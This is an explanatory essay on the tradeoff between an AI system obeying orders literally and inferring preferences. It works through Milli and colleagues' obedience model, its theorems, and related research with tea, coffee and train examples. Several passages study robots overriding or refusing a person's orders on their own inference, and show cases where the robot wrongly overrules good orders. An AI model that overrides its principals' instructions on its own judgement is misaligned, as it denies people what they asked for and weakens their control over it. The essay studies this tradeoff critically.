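# Obedience and value: how much an AI system loses by following orders literally

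## What is the difference between following an order and serving the person who gave it?

In AI research, obedience means the degree to which a system follows a person's orders. People give orders for a purpose, but the orders sometimes serve it badly because people mistype, forget, overlook a better option or press the wrong button. A system that follows every order literally carries out these mistakes too. A system that works out what the person wants and acts on that can catch some of them, but if it misunderstands what the person wants, it will also override good orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this tradeoff mathematically.

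"Should Robots be Obedient?" illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. If the owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in the snow, the car should certainly let her. If a child switches on the manual driving mode by accident, the car should keep driving itself. Both inputs would switch the car to manual control, so no rule based on the input alone, whether "always hand over" or "never hand over", gets both cases right.

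Vehicle regulators have had to provide for both following a driver's orders and serving the driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake for long stretches on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Its introduction says the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules limit this. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and a tug on the steering wheel counts only above a threshold of force and duration, which varies with the driver's attentiveness. The car may also weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The double press only checks that the driver meant to give an order. Suppressing an input is a much bigger step, because the car may be overriding an order the driver did mean to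 give.

### Four senses of "what the person wants"

Suppose a traveller types to her software assistant, "Book me the 6.15 to Leeds tomorrow." Taken literally, this means the 6.15 in the morning. She meant the 6.15 in the evening, as anyone who knew her working hours would guess. She would have preferred the 5.50 in the evening, which arrives sooner for the same fare, had she noticed it. She also has a fever, so staying at home may be better for her, though she would rather travel. An assistant would act differently depending on whether it followed her words, her intention, her preference or her interests.

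Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes more finely between the things an AI could follow and finds problems with each. Following instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted. King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following intentions is better, but a person can intend something misinformed or harmful. Preferences can mean either those a person's behaviour reveals or those the person would have if rational and well informed. Revealed preferences include wants that harm the person who has them, and people who have had little tend to want little. Serving a person's interests avoids much of this, but stealing, for example, can be in someone's interest without their being entitled to do it.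 Gabriel therefore adds moral values to the list and ends up favouring principles that combine several of these aims.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, lists similar things for the models to attend to: a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, so giving only one would be too literal. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. The document calls for balancing these considerations but gives no formula for weighing them.

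The formal work on obedience concerns only people's preferences, so the traveller's fever matters in the mathematics only as far as she cares about her health. If she doesn't care about it, a system that serves her preferences perfectly will book the train. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) criticises current practice on similar grounds, describing an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal are not a sufficient target because they may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) still uses preferences, but as proxies for the values and reasons from which people construct them. These objections don't challenge the logic of the formal results, but they do affect how much we should care about what those results measure, which is how well a system satisfies preferences.

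### From "Do What I Mean" to robots that refuse

The idea that a machine should sometimes depart from a literal command goes back at least to "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, an error-correcting facility that Warren Teitelman added to a version of the programming language Lisp. Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* dates it to 1970, while Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) gives 1968. One night, while working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters, he realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood him anyway. He changed the system so that when it found a name it did not recognise, it searched a list of likely words instead of stopping with an error. If the nearest word differed only by a doubled letter or two swapped ones, DWIM made the correction and printed a notice. If the match was looser, it asked for approval. If nobody answered,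 it waited a while, then made the correction only if the match was close enough.

DWIM had a sensible policy on when to overrule a user, needing less permission as its guess got safer, but it handled only a narrow class of mistakes. The Interlisp manual's chapter on *DWIM* describes them as errors that another Lisp programmer could correct with no information about the program's purpose. DWIM recovered what the user meant to type and helped to run it, even if it was a bad program.

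By the 1990s some researchers were worrying about the damage an agent could do while carrying out an order. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They proposed giving the agent's planner two kinds of standing constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint overrides orders, so if the agent can free the space only by destroying files that have no backup, it must refuse. It may delete the files if it can copy them to tape first. A "restore" constraint, such as recompressing any file the agent has had to unpack, applies only when it doesn't conflict with an order. Someone has to write all of these constraints in advance. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a full ranking of outcomes instead, but decided against it because finding the best plan,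 rather than an acceptable one, could require the agent to examine every possible plan.

Writing in The Conversation, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz describes commands that a robot should not carry out. A forgetful owner asks a household robot to wash "dirty clothes" that have just come out of the washer. A preschooler tells it to throw a ball out of the window. The owner of a robot car tells it to back up while the dog is asleep behind it. His laboratory's robot had a general rule that let it refuse actions that could cause harm. The rule is hard to apply because a ball thrown from a window may land safely in the yard or make a driver swerve, and Scheutz concedes that the programs were far from handling his own examples.

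All of this work offers reasons to depart from an order, but none of it quantifies what a system loses by obeying or risks by disobeying. Quantifying these requires a model that assigns numbers to orders, preferences and outcomes.

### The model

Milli and colleagues model a game between a person and a robot, where "robot" means any autonomous system, including software. In each round, the person orders one of the available actions. The robot remembers all the orders so far and takes an action, which may differ from the one just ordered. Stopping is one of the available actions, and an order to stop is treated like any other. Both players then receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to learn this from the orders.

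The reward has a simple form. A list of numbers φ(a) describes the features of what action a brings about, and a list of weights θ records how much the person cares about each feature. To get the value of an action, multiply each feature by its weight and add up:

value of a = θ·φ(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Suppose the traveller cares about speed and cheapness, with weights θ = (2, 1). A fast, expensive train scores 2 on speed and −1 on cheapness, so its value to her is 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3. A slow, cheap train scores 0 on speed and 1 on cheapness, so its value is 1. The robot can see which train is faster and which is cheaper, but not the weights she gives to speed and cheapness.

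If she were fully rational, she would order the fast train every time. In the model, she is instead *noisily rational*, which means that she usually gives the best order and errs less often when the error would be worse. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to exp(θ·φ(a)/β), where β is the noise level. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity.) With β = 2, she orders the fast train about 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5 she orders it 98 per cent of the time, and with β = 10 only 55 per cent, which is close to chance. If β stays at 2 but the better train is better by 6 units instead of 2, she orders it 95 per cent of the time.

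The two kinds of robot that matter most are the literally obedient robot ("blind obedience" in the original paper) and the inferring robot. The literally obedient robot always takes the action in the order. The inferring robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes whichever action is best by that estimate, without asking the person first. That action is often the one ordered, but the robot treats the order only as evidence about θ, so how well it serves the person depends heavily on how good its estimate is.

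This kind of estimation is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, is to find a reward that would explain given behaviour. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, many values of θ can yield the same behaviour. For example, if a traveller who never errs orders the slow train, that order fits any weights that put cheapness above speed.

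The obedience rate, O, is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the expected value of what the robot does minus the value of carrying out the order. For the waiter, O is the share of customers who get what they ordered, and Δ is how much happier customers are, on average, than if he had always brought them what they ordered.

Suppose the traveller faces the same two trains in every round, with β = 2. A literally obedient robot has O = 1 and Δ = 0 by definition. If an inferring robot has got her weights right, it books the fast train every time. This matches her order in 73 per cent of rounds and gains her 2 units in the other 27 per cent, so O = 0.73 and Δ is about 0.54. If it has wrongly concluded that she cares mainly about cheapness, it books the slow train every time, O falls to 0.27, and Δ is about −1.46. She loses nearly three times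 as much from the wrong inference as she gains from the right one, because most of her orders were right to begin with. Milli and colleagues prove general conditions under which an inferring robot does better than an obedient one, but the larger possible loss in this example suggests why one might hesitate to build a robot that infers.

### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the robot's reward is the person's reward, so any disobedience is an attempt to help, however inept. It also assumes that there is only one person, so it doesn't fit the case of the child in the car well. The child is not the owner, but the model can represent her pressing the button only as the owner's mistake.

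Preferences also stay fixed in the model. The weights θ are the same in every round, so old orders are as good a guide as new ones. Yet *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cautions that people's values and preferences are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit. If the traveller gets a large pay rise and stops minding about fares, a robot that weighs all her past orders equally will keep trying to save her money for some time.

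Milli and colleagues begin with a more general model, which they call a supervision POMDP, where an action can change later situations. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of a series of choices in which part of the situation stays hidden. They then simplify the model by making the rounds independent, so that nothing the robot does in one round affects the choices available in the next. This makes the analysis much simpler, since the best action is just the one with the highest expected value now. It also removes lasting damage from the model, so the files that the agent in Weld and Etzioni deleted would, in effect, be back on the disk in the next round.

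The guarantees for the inferring robot require a correct model of the person. The robot must know every feature she cares about, and her mistakes must follow the noisy pattern above. Milli and colleagues say that people are not really noisily rational. Random slips tend to cancel out over many orders, but a settled false belief does not. If the traveller wrongly thinks the slow train has better seats and keeps ordering it for that reason, the robot will conclude that she likes slow or cheap trains. The method also assumes that the robot's presence doesn't affect the orders she gives. A traveller who knew that her assistant was learning from every booking might choose some of them to teach it something.

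## When does a robot that infers preferences do better than one that obeys?

Suppose a person orders one drink a day from a robot, either tea or coffee. She always prefers the same drink, which is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. The robot initially considers tea and coffee equally likely to be her preference. Each day she orders the drink she prefers with probability 0.8, and her mistakes on different days are independent. In the model's terms, her noise level β is about 0.72.

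A literally obedient robot brings her the right drink on 80 per cent of days, so it earns 0.80 a day however long it serves her. A robot that infers her preference can do better by counting her orders. A coffee lover is four times as likely as a tea lover to order coffee (0.8 against 0.2), so each coffee order multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by four, and each tea order divides them by four. The odds therefore favour whichever drink she has ordered more often, including today, so the robot brings that one. If the count is level, it brings what she ordered today.

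The robot obeys on day 1 because it has only one order to go on. It obeys again on day 2, since the new order either matches the first or ties the count. It can first disobey on day 3. If she ordered tea twice and now orders coffee, the odds on tea drop from 16:1 to 4:1, so the robot still brings tea. The robot is right to overrule her if she makes a mistake after two correct orders, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. It is wrong to do so if she orders correctly after two mistakes, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The robot therefore disobeys 16 per cent of the time on day 3, so O = 0.84, and the autonomy advantage Δ is 0.128 − 0.032 = 0.096.

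| Day | Value of following the majority | Δ | O | Rightly disobeys | Wrongly disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.096 | 0.840 | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.896 | 0.096 | 0.891 | 10.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.142 | 0.814 | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.167 | 0.806 | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.199 | 0.800 | 19.9% | under 0.1% |

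Obedience rises temporarily on day 4. The robot then overrules the human only if all three earlier orders disagree with that day's order, because if only two disagree, the count is tied at two each. Compared with day 3, right and wrong refusals fall by the same number, so Δ does not change.

### Why a gain requires some disobedience

Milli and colleagues begin by observing, in Remark 1, that if Δ is positive, O must be below 1. Whenever the robot obeys, its action has the same value as the order, so the difference between them is zero. Δ is the average of these differences, so it is zero for a robot that always obeys.

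The same reasoning gives a useful way to split the advantage:

Δ = (1 − O) × (average gain when the robot disobeys)

On day 3 the robot disobeys 16 per cent of the time and gains 0.6 on average when it does, so its overall average gain over obeying is 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096. The average gain from disobeying can be negative, as it was for the robot that mistook the traveller for a bargain hunter. But a robot can do better than its orders only if it sometimes disobeys them.

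### Why acting on the average preference never loses on average

According to Theorem 1, the best possible robot in this game infers the person's preferences using the posterior mean, and its Δ is not negative in any round. The posterior mean is the average of all the preferences the person might have, weighted by how probable each is given her orders.

Since rounds are independent, the best the robot can do is take the action with the highest expected value now. The value of an action is a sum of weights times features, and for a sum like this the average value over many possible weights equals the value at the average weights:

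expected value of a = E[θ·φ(a)] = E[θ]·φ(a)

Here E means the average given all the orders so far. In the traveller example, suppose her orders leave two equally likely possibilities for her weights on speed and cheapness, (2, 1) and (0, 3). The fast train, with features (2, −1), is worth 3 to her in the first case and −3 in the second, which averages to 0. The slow train, with features (0, 1), is worth 1 or 3, which averages to 2, so the robot books the slow train. It can get the same averages directly from the average weights, (1, 2), even though these are not her weights in either case.

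The action she ordered is one of the options the robot compares. The robot takes a different action only if that action's expected value is at least as high, given everything the robot knows, including her order. This holds after every possible sequence of orders, so it also holds on average over them, and Δ cannot be negative.

The robot learns from the human's orders, which she gives whatever it does. It therefore doesn't need to try actions that look worse just to gather information, so it doesn't have to do badly at first in order to do better later.

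Milli and colleagues add that Δ is zero in every round only if the best robot is literally obedient. Ties are a small exception. On day 2, a robot that brings yesterday's drink when tea and coffee are tied would disobey 32 per cent of the time, but Δ would still be zero.

### How large the gain becomes

Theorem 1 rules out an expected loss but leaves open how much the robot gains. The most any robot could add in a round is the value of the best action minus the value of the person's order, averaged over the orders she might give. For the drinks, this maximum is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Theorem 2 applies to any inferring robot whose estimate is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the person's true preferences as orders accumulate. The robot's Δ then approaches the maximum. Its obedience rate approaches the probability that her order is the best one available, because it eventually obeys only those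 orders.

To prove this, Milli and colleagues consider separately the cases where the estimate is right and where it is wrong. When it is right, the robot takes the best action and gains the full advantage. It also follows her order if and only if the order is optimal, provided it breaks ties in her favour. When the estimate is wrong, the robot may lose something, but the loss is limited because values in the model are bounded. The shortfall from the maximum is at most the probability of a wrong estimate times the largest possible loss, and that probability goes to zero. On day 5 the drinks robot is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time and a wrong drink reduces the value by 1, so it falls short by 0.058.

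The proof takes consistency to mean that the estimate eventually equals the true weights with probability approaching 1. Statisticians usually ask only that the estimate get arbitrarily close, and a posterior mean over continuous weights will almost never be exactly right. The theorem's result about value still holds under this weaker definition. If the estimated weights lie within a distance ε of the true ones, the action that looks best can be worse than the true best by at most 2εB, where B is the length of the longest feature vector, and this bound shrinks with ε. The result about obedience needs an extra condition, that exact ties between different actions be rare. Otherwise a tiny error in the estimate could make the robot refuse an order in favour of something equally good, which would keep O too low even though the human would lose nothing.

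Diaconis and Freedman explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) that, for smooth models with a finite number of unknowns, the posterior mean converges on the truth if and only if the truth lies in the support of the prior. Roughly, the robot must start by giving some probability to every neighbourhood of her true weights. Otherwise its estimate will not converge on them, however many orders she gives. With infinitely many unknowns, this condition may not be enough. Freedman showed in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that, for almost any false answer, one can construct a prior that gives the truth a chance but still leads to the false answer. The robot's model here has a finite list of weights, so this problem does not apply to it. We would need a separate argument for a robot that tried to learn preferences of unlimited complexity.

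The robot must also be able to learn the weights from the orders. If a traveller only ever chooses between the same two trains, many sets of weights fit those choices. This does no harm until the railway introduces a third train, which those sets may rank differently.

### Noisier people gain more, later

Milli and colleagues simulated a larger version of the game, with ten actions, ten features and a noise level of 2. They drew the person's ten weights from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at the start of each run, and drew new features for every action from the same distribution in each round. Their robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, which takes less computation than the posterior mean and ignores prior beliefs. Over 100 rounds, Δ rose towards its maximum while obedience fell towards the proportion of orders that were optimal, as in the drinks table.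 Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, had already found that acting on preferences inferred from an imperfect agent could serve those preferences much better than the agent's own behaviour did.

A robot that infers preferences can gain more over an obedient one when the person's orders are worse, because the best action is worth the same whoever gives the orders. With these settings, the best of ten actions is worth about 4.7 on average and a random one about 0. A robot that knew the weights would therefore add about 4.7 a round for a person who ordered at random, and less for anyone more careful. Remark 2 gives the general result that, in the limit, Δ is higher for people whose orders are worse.

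But noisier orders also give the robot less information about what the person wants. Milli and colleagues varied the noise level from 1 to 10 and compared Δ at several points up to step 500. Δ had a higher maximum for noisier people but took longer to approach it. In the drinks example, if the person orders correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the eventual gain is 0.4 instead of 0.2. On day 3, though, Δ is 0.048, half of what it is for the more careful person, and it does not overtake hers until day 17. Even then, the robot brings the careless person the right drink only about 80 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent for the careful person. Δ measures how much the robot improves on a person's orders, so it can be large even when the robot still serves her badly.

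The pattern breaks down at the extreme. A person who picks her drink by tossing a coin has the most to gain from a robot that knows her preference, but her orders contain no information about it. A robot that starts from even odds therefore never learns anything, and Δ stays at zero.

### When literal obedience is best

By Theorem 3, the best robot is literally obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational.

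If the person giving orders is rational and the robot's model of her is correct, the robot can discard every set of weights that would make any of her orders a mistake. Today's ordered action then ranks highest under every remaining set. An action's value under the average of those sets is the average of its values under each one, so the ordered action also ranks highest under the average, and the robot obeys.

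For the other direction, suppose that the best robot obeys in every round. Then Δ is always zero. By Theorem 2, Δ also approaches the maximum advantage, so the maximum advantage must shrink to zero, and the human's orders must eventually be as good as the best actions. In the model her tendency to err doesn't change over time, so if she makes no mistakes late in the game, she made none at the start.

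However, the theorem applies to the whole run. The best drinks robot obeys every order for two days from a person who is wrong one time in five. A test over those two days could not distinguish it from one that always obeys.

### Do models of people beat people?

Psychologists found a closely related result about half a century earlier. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had used only scores from a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients as more psychotic or more neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted their ratings from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 86 per cent of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still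 did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction make him rate the same profile differently at different times, while a formula fitted to his ratings keeps his policy without the fluctuations. In support of this, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings was more accurate than the typical individual's, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse than the average itself. Averaging had presumably removed most of the random error already, leaving the formula little to remove. For individuals, the formula raised the typical correlation with the true diagnosis slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31.

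A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks. The average improvement in correlation was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, as we would expect from Remark 2 if novices make more random errors. I would not rely on that comparison, because novices and experts mostly did different tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann don't rely on it either, and they report no clear evidence that expertise matters. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers suggestive evidence from a better-controlled comparison. In that study, 1,440 people estimated monthly temperatures in cities around the world, and models trained on the estimates improved accuracy most in the hardest condition, where Americans were guessing about the southern hemisphere.

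These studies are about judgements of fact, which can be checked against a diagnosis or a thermometer reading. Preferences have no such outside check, so the studies support only the statistical half of the argument, that modelling a person's decisions can remove random error from them. They also illustrate how much depends on the errors being independent. In an experiment by Vul and Pashler, described in *Measuring the crowd within again*, people answered general knowledge questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and averaging helped more when the second guess came three weeks later and depended less on the first. According to *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, combining several decisions by the same observer also improves the matching of unfamiliar faces. But Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within,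 are affected*, found no benefit from pooling one person's estimates after practice had made those estimates accurate and nearly identical.

The drinks robot would gain nothing from inferring preferences if the person repeated her first order every day, right or wrong. Three orders for tea would then contain no more information than one, and the majority order would still be right 80 per cent of the time on day 3 and every day after.

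### How far "always" goes

Milli and colleagues write in their abstract that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences "can always perform better" than one that follows her literal order. This is a fair summary of the theorems if "always" means that, for any imperfect person in the model, the inferring robot eventually does better on average. Readers could easily take it as a stronger claim.

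A robot that infers preferences does not do better in every round or on every order. The drinks robot gains nothing on the first two days. On day 3, one in five of its refusals is a mistake, and the person who asked for the right drink gets the wrong one because she sometimes ordered wrongly before.

The average also covers different people. Suppose nine customers in ten prefer coffee and the robot knows it. A new customer orders tea. Her order cuts the odds that she prefers coffee from 9:1 to 9:4, so the robot still brings coffee. On the first day it brings everybody coffee, which is right 90 per cent of the time and beats obedience by 0.10. Coffee lovers gain 0.2 each from this policy and tea lovers lose 0.8 each. A tea lover does worse than under literal obedience on four of the first five days and is consistently better off only from the sixth day on. Theorem 1 holds throughout, but she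 might reasonably object that the coffee lovers' gains don't compensate her.

All of this assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose a person prefers tea but habitually taps the first item on the menu, which is coffee, so she orders coffee four days out of five. A literally obedient robot brings her tea one day in five and earns an average of 0.2 per day. The inferring robot treats her most frequent order as the best guide to what she likes. Its expected earnings are 0.104 on day 3 and 0.058 on day 5, and eventually it stops bringing her tea, so Δ approaches −0.2. More evidence makes the robot do worse because it strengthens a false conclusion. With two drinks, the habit does lasting harm only if it makes the wrong order the more common one. If she ordered coffee only two days in five, the robot would still eventually settle on tea.

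*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and be quite wrong about what the person values. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A method that treats departures from the best choice as noise infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The paper's method allows for temptation, defined as a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This is because an agent subject to temptation may choose one place more often even though it values the other more overall.

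Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot cannot learn both a person's preferences and her biases from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a combination of a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is how she turns wants into actions, including any irrationality. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. For example, a coffee lover who orders tea by mistake one day in five gives the same orders as a tea lover who orders coffee by mistake four days in five, so a robot cannot tell them apart however many orders it sees.

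Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second description, perverse as it seems, can't be dismissed as more complicated than the first. Suppose we reverse both parts of the sensible account of a person, so that she wants the opposite of what we thought and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any more code to write down. To rule it out, the robot's designer has to supply an assumption about how people's actions relate to their wants, which in the drinks example was the 0.8.

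The assumption about human rationality can come partly from data. If the robot has another source of information about what people want, it can compare this with what they do and learn how they go wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this in simulation, where the system had access to the true rewards for some tasks. Learning the biases helped a little, but it required replacing an exact model of planning with a neural network, whose inaccuracy hurt performance far more than learning the biases improved it. An exact model with a slightly wrong assumption about rationality therefore did better.

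## How does the way a robot learns preferences affect how often it obeys?

The best possible robot in the model of Milli and colleagues acts on the posterior mean, the average of all the preferences the person might have. Computing that average can take a great deal of computation when a task has many features, so designers often use a single guess instead. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the most probable set of preferences, given the robot's prior beliefs and the orders so far. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set that makes the orders most probable, ignoring prior beliefs. A robot eventually gains the full advantage with any estimate that converges on the truth, so the choice matters mostly when the robot has seen few orders.

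The traveller choosing between a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one shows how the three can differ. Suppose that, before she orders anything, her assistant gives an 84 per cent chance to the weights (2, 1), which make the fast train worth 3 to her and the slow one 1. It gives the other 16 per cent to the weights (0, 3), which make the fast train worth −3 and the slow one 3. She then orders the slow train. At a noise level of 2, someone with the first weights would order it 27 per cent of the time, and someone with the second 95 per cent. After her order, the assistant therefore gives the first weights a chance of about 60 per cent and the second about 40 per cent.

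A MAP robot treats the more likely weights as true and books the fast train, against her order. A posterior mean robot calculates that the fast train is worth 0.6 to her on average and the slow one 1.8, so it books the slow train. A maximum likelihood robot also books the slow train, because it chooses the weights under which her order had a probability of 95 per cent over those under which it had 27 per cent. The MAP robot goes wrong because it ignores how much she would lose if the less likely weights were true.

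Considering several possible goals also helps in more realistic tasks. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to watch a simulated person doing household jobs, guess the person's goal and fetch what was needed. A model that kept several weighted guesses sped up the jobs by 19.1 per cent, compared with 10.3 per cent for a version that kept only its most probable guess. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to committing too early to a goal that could be wrong.

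### Orders that no inferring robot follows

A robot that infers preferences can follow an order only if some set of preferences would make that order the best one, whichever estimate the robot uses. Milli and colleagues call this Lemma 1 and illustrate it with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the person's two weights add up to s, the actions are worth −s, 0 and s. The third action is best when s is positive, and the first when s is negative. The middle action is best only when s is zero, where all three tie, so no other estimate would lead the robot to choose it.

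An order like this can be sensible. Suppose a robot describes each cup of coffee by one feature, the amount of sugar. It can represent a person who likes more sugar or one who likes less, but not one who likes exactly one spoonful. If that person orders one spoonful, the robot brings her none or the maximum, however often she repeats the order. Adding the square of the amount as a second feature would solve the problem, because the robot could then represent a preference for an amount in between.

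The problem never came up in Milli and colleagues' main simulations, because with ten random actions and ten features, every action is best for some weights. With only one feature, the robot could follow just two of the ten possible orders, those for the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature.

### The first order

Theorem 4 shows that if any inferring robot would follow a noisily rational person's first order, the maximum likelihood robot would follow it too. The theorem does not guarantee this for the other two estimates. In the earlier example of the traveller's assistant, a MAP robot can refuse a first order that a posterior mean robot would follow.

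The proof has to deal with the fact that there may be no maximum likelihood estimate after a single order. If the traveller orders the fast train, the weights (2, 1) give that order a probability of 73 per cent. Doubling the weights to (4, 2) raises it to 88 per cent, and multiplying the original weights by ten raises it above 99.99 per cent. Larger multiples bring the probability closer to 1, but it never reaches 1, so no weights fit best.

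Milli and colleagues therefore cap the size of the weights at some large number. If an order is the best action under some weights and the cap is high enough, some permitted weights give that order a probability above one half. The best-fitting weights must give it at least as high a probability, so it is the most probable action under them. In this model, the person's most probable order is also the action that is best for her, so the robot does what she said.

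Milli and colleagues like this property because it gives people the "benefit of the doubt" when the robot has the least information about them. But it applies only to the first order. After that, a maximum likelihood robot weighs new orders against old ones and may refuse to obey.

A strong prior can make the posterior mean and MAP robots both refuse a first order. They refused the new customer who ordered tea where nine in ten customers prefer coffee and orders are right 80 per cent of the time. After her order, the odds are still 9:4 in favour of coffee, so the probability that she prefers tea is 4/13, or about 0.31, and a robot that uses the prior (the "Bayesian" robot in the table) brings her coffee. The maximum likelihood robot ignores the prior and brings her tea, because a tea lover orders tea with probability 0.8 and a coffee lover does so with probability 0.2. The table shows how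 often each robot brings the right drink.

| Day | Bayesian robot, all customers | Bayesian robot, tea lovers only | Maximum likelihood robot, all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 51.2% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 73.7% | 94.2% |

The average gain from using the prior shrinks from 10 points on the first day to less than 3 on the fifth, and the prior makes the robot serve tea lovers worse. The maximum likelihood robot serves tea lovers and coffee lovers equally well. It is also more obedient, following every order on day 1 and 84 per cent on day 3, while the Bayesian robot follows 74 and 80 per cent.

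The improvement also depends on having the right prior. On the first day the Bayesian robot brings everybody coffee, so it is right only for customers who prefer coffee. If its owner moves it to a café where only half of customers do, it starts out right 50 per cent of the time, while the maximum likelihood robot is still right 80 per cent of the time. Using this prior on the first day helps only if more than 80 per cent of customers prefer coffee. A designer who is unsure of the prior therefore has a good reason to ignore it at first. Another advantage of the maximum likelihood robot is that its choices don't depend on the noise level it assumes.

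### Is the person acting for herself or teaching?

All three estimates assume that the person orders what she wants without thinking about what the robot will learn. People behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted points, and the participants knew which. One group earned money only for their own score. The other group also earned money for the score of a learner who would watch them and then cross a different grid.

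The first group took efficient routes. The second made detours across the safe colours and went back over tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the first group. A standard maximum likelihood method, which did not account for teaching, learned the value of the colours better from the second group.

A robot could go further and assume that the person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares this with the usual assumption that she is acting for herself. The paper calls a robot that makes the usual assumption a "literal robot", but the term has nothing to do with literal obedience. That robot infers the person's goal from her behaviour, as the inferring robots above do, so I'll call it the ordinary robot. I'll call the one that assumes it is being taught the signal-reading robot.

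In their example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It starts with even odds, then sees a person who could take either the grass or the pavement choose the pavement. If the grass were allowed, someone acting for herself would take either route with equal probability, so a robot that assumes she is acting for herself concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. A teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that it is forbidden. That conclusion is much too strong if she was only going home.

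Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst (ties are possible):

1. signal-reading robot, person teaching
2. ordinary robot, person teaching
3. ordinary robot, person acting for herself
4. signal-reading robot, person acting for herself

The proof has three steps. With a teacher, the signal-reading robot does at least as well as the ordinary robot because it is, by definition, the best response to a teacher. The ordinary robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone acting for herself, because a teacher chooses her behaviour to help that robot. With someone acting for herself, the ordinary robot does at least as well as the signal-reading robot because it is the best response to such a person. Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is therefore at least as bad as the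 opposite mistake, and the ordinary robot's worst case is at least as good as the signal-reading robot's.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot had to work out which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours a participant had faced. As the proof predicts, the signal-reading robot did worse with people acting for themselves than the ordinary robot did with people who were teaching. But the ordinary robot also did slightly better than the signal-reading robot with people who were teaching, where the signal-reading robot should have done better according to the ranking. That difference was not statistically significant.

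Part of the explanation is that not everyone in the teaching group taught the way the model expects. Only 70 per cent of them were better described by the teaching model than by the ordinary one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the signal-reading robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the ordinary robot's barely changed. That would still have beaten the ordinary robot, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

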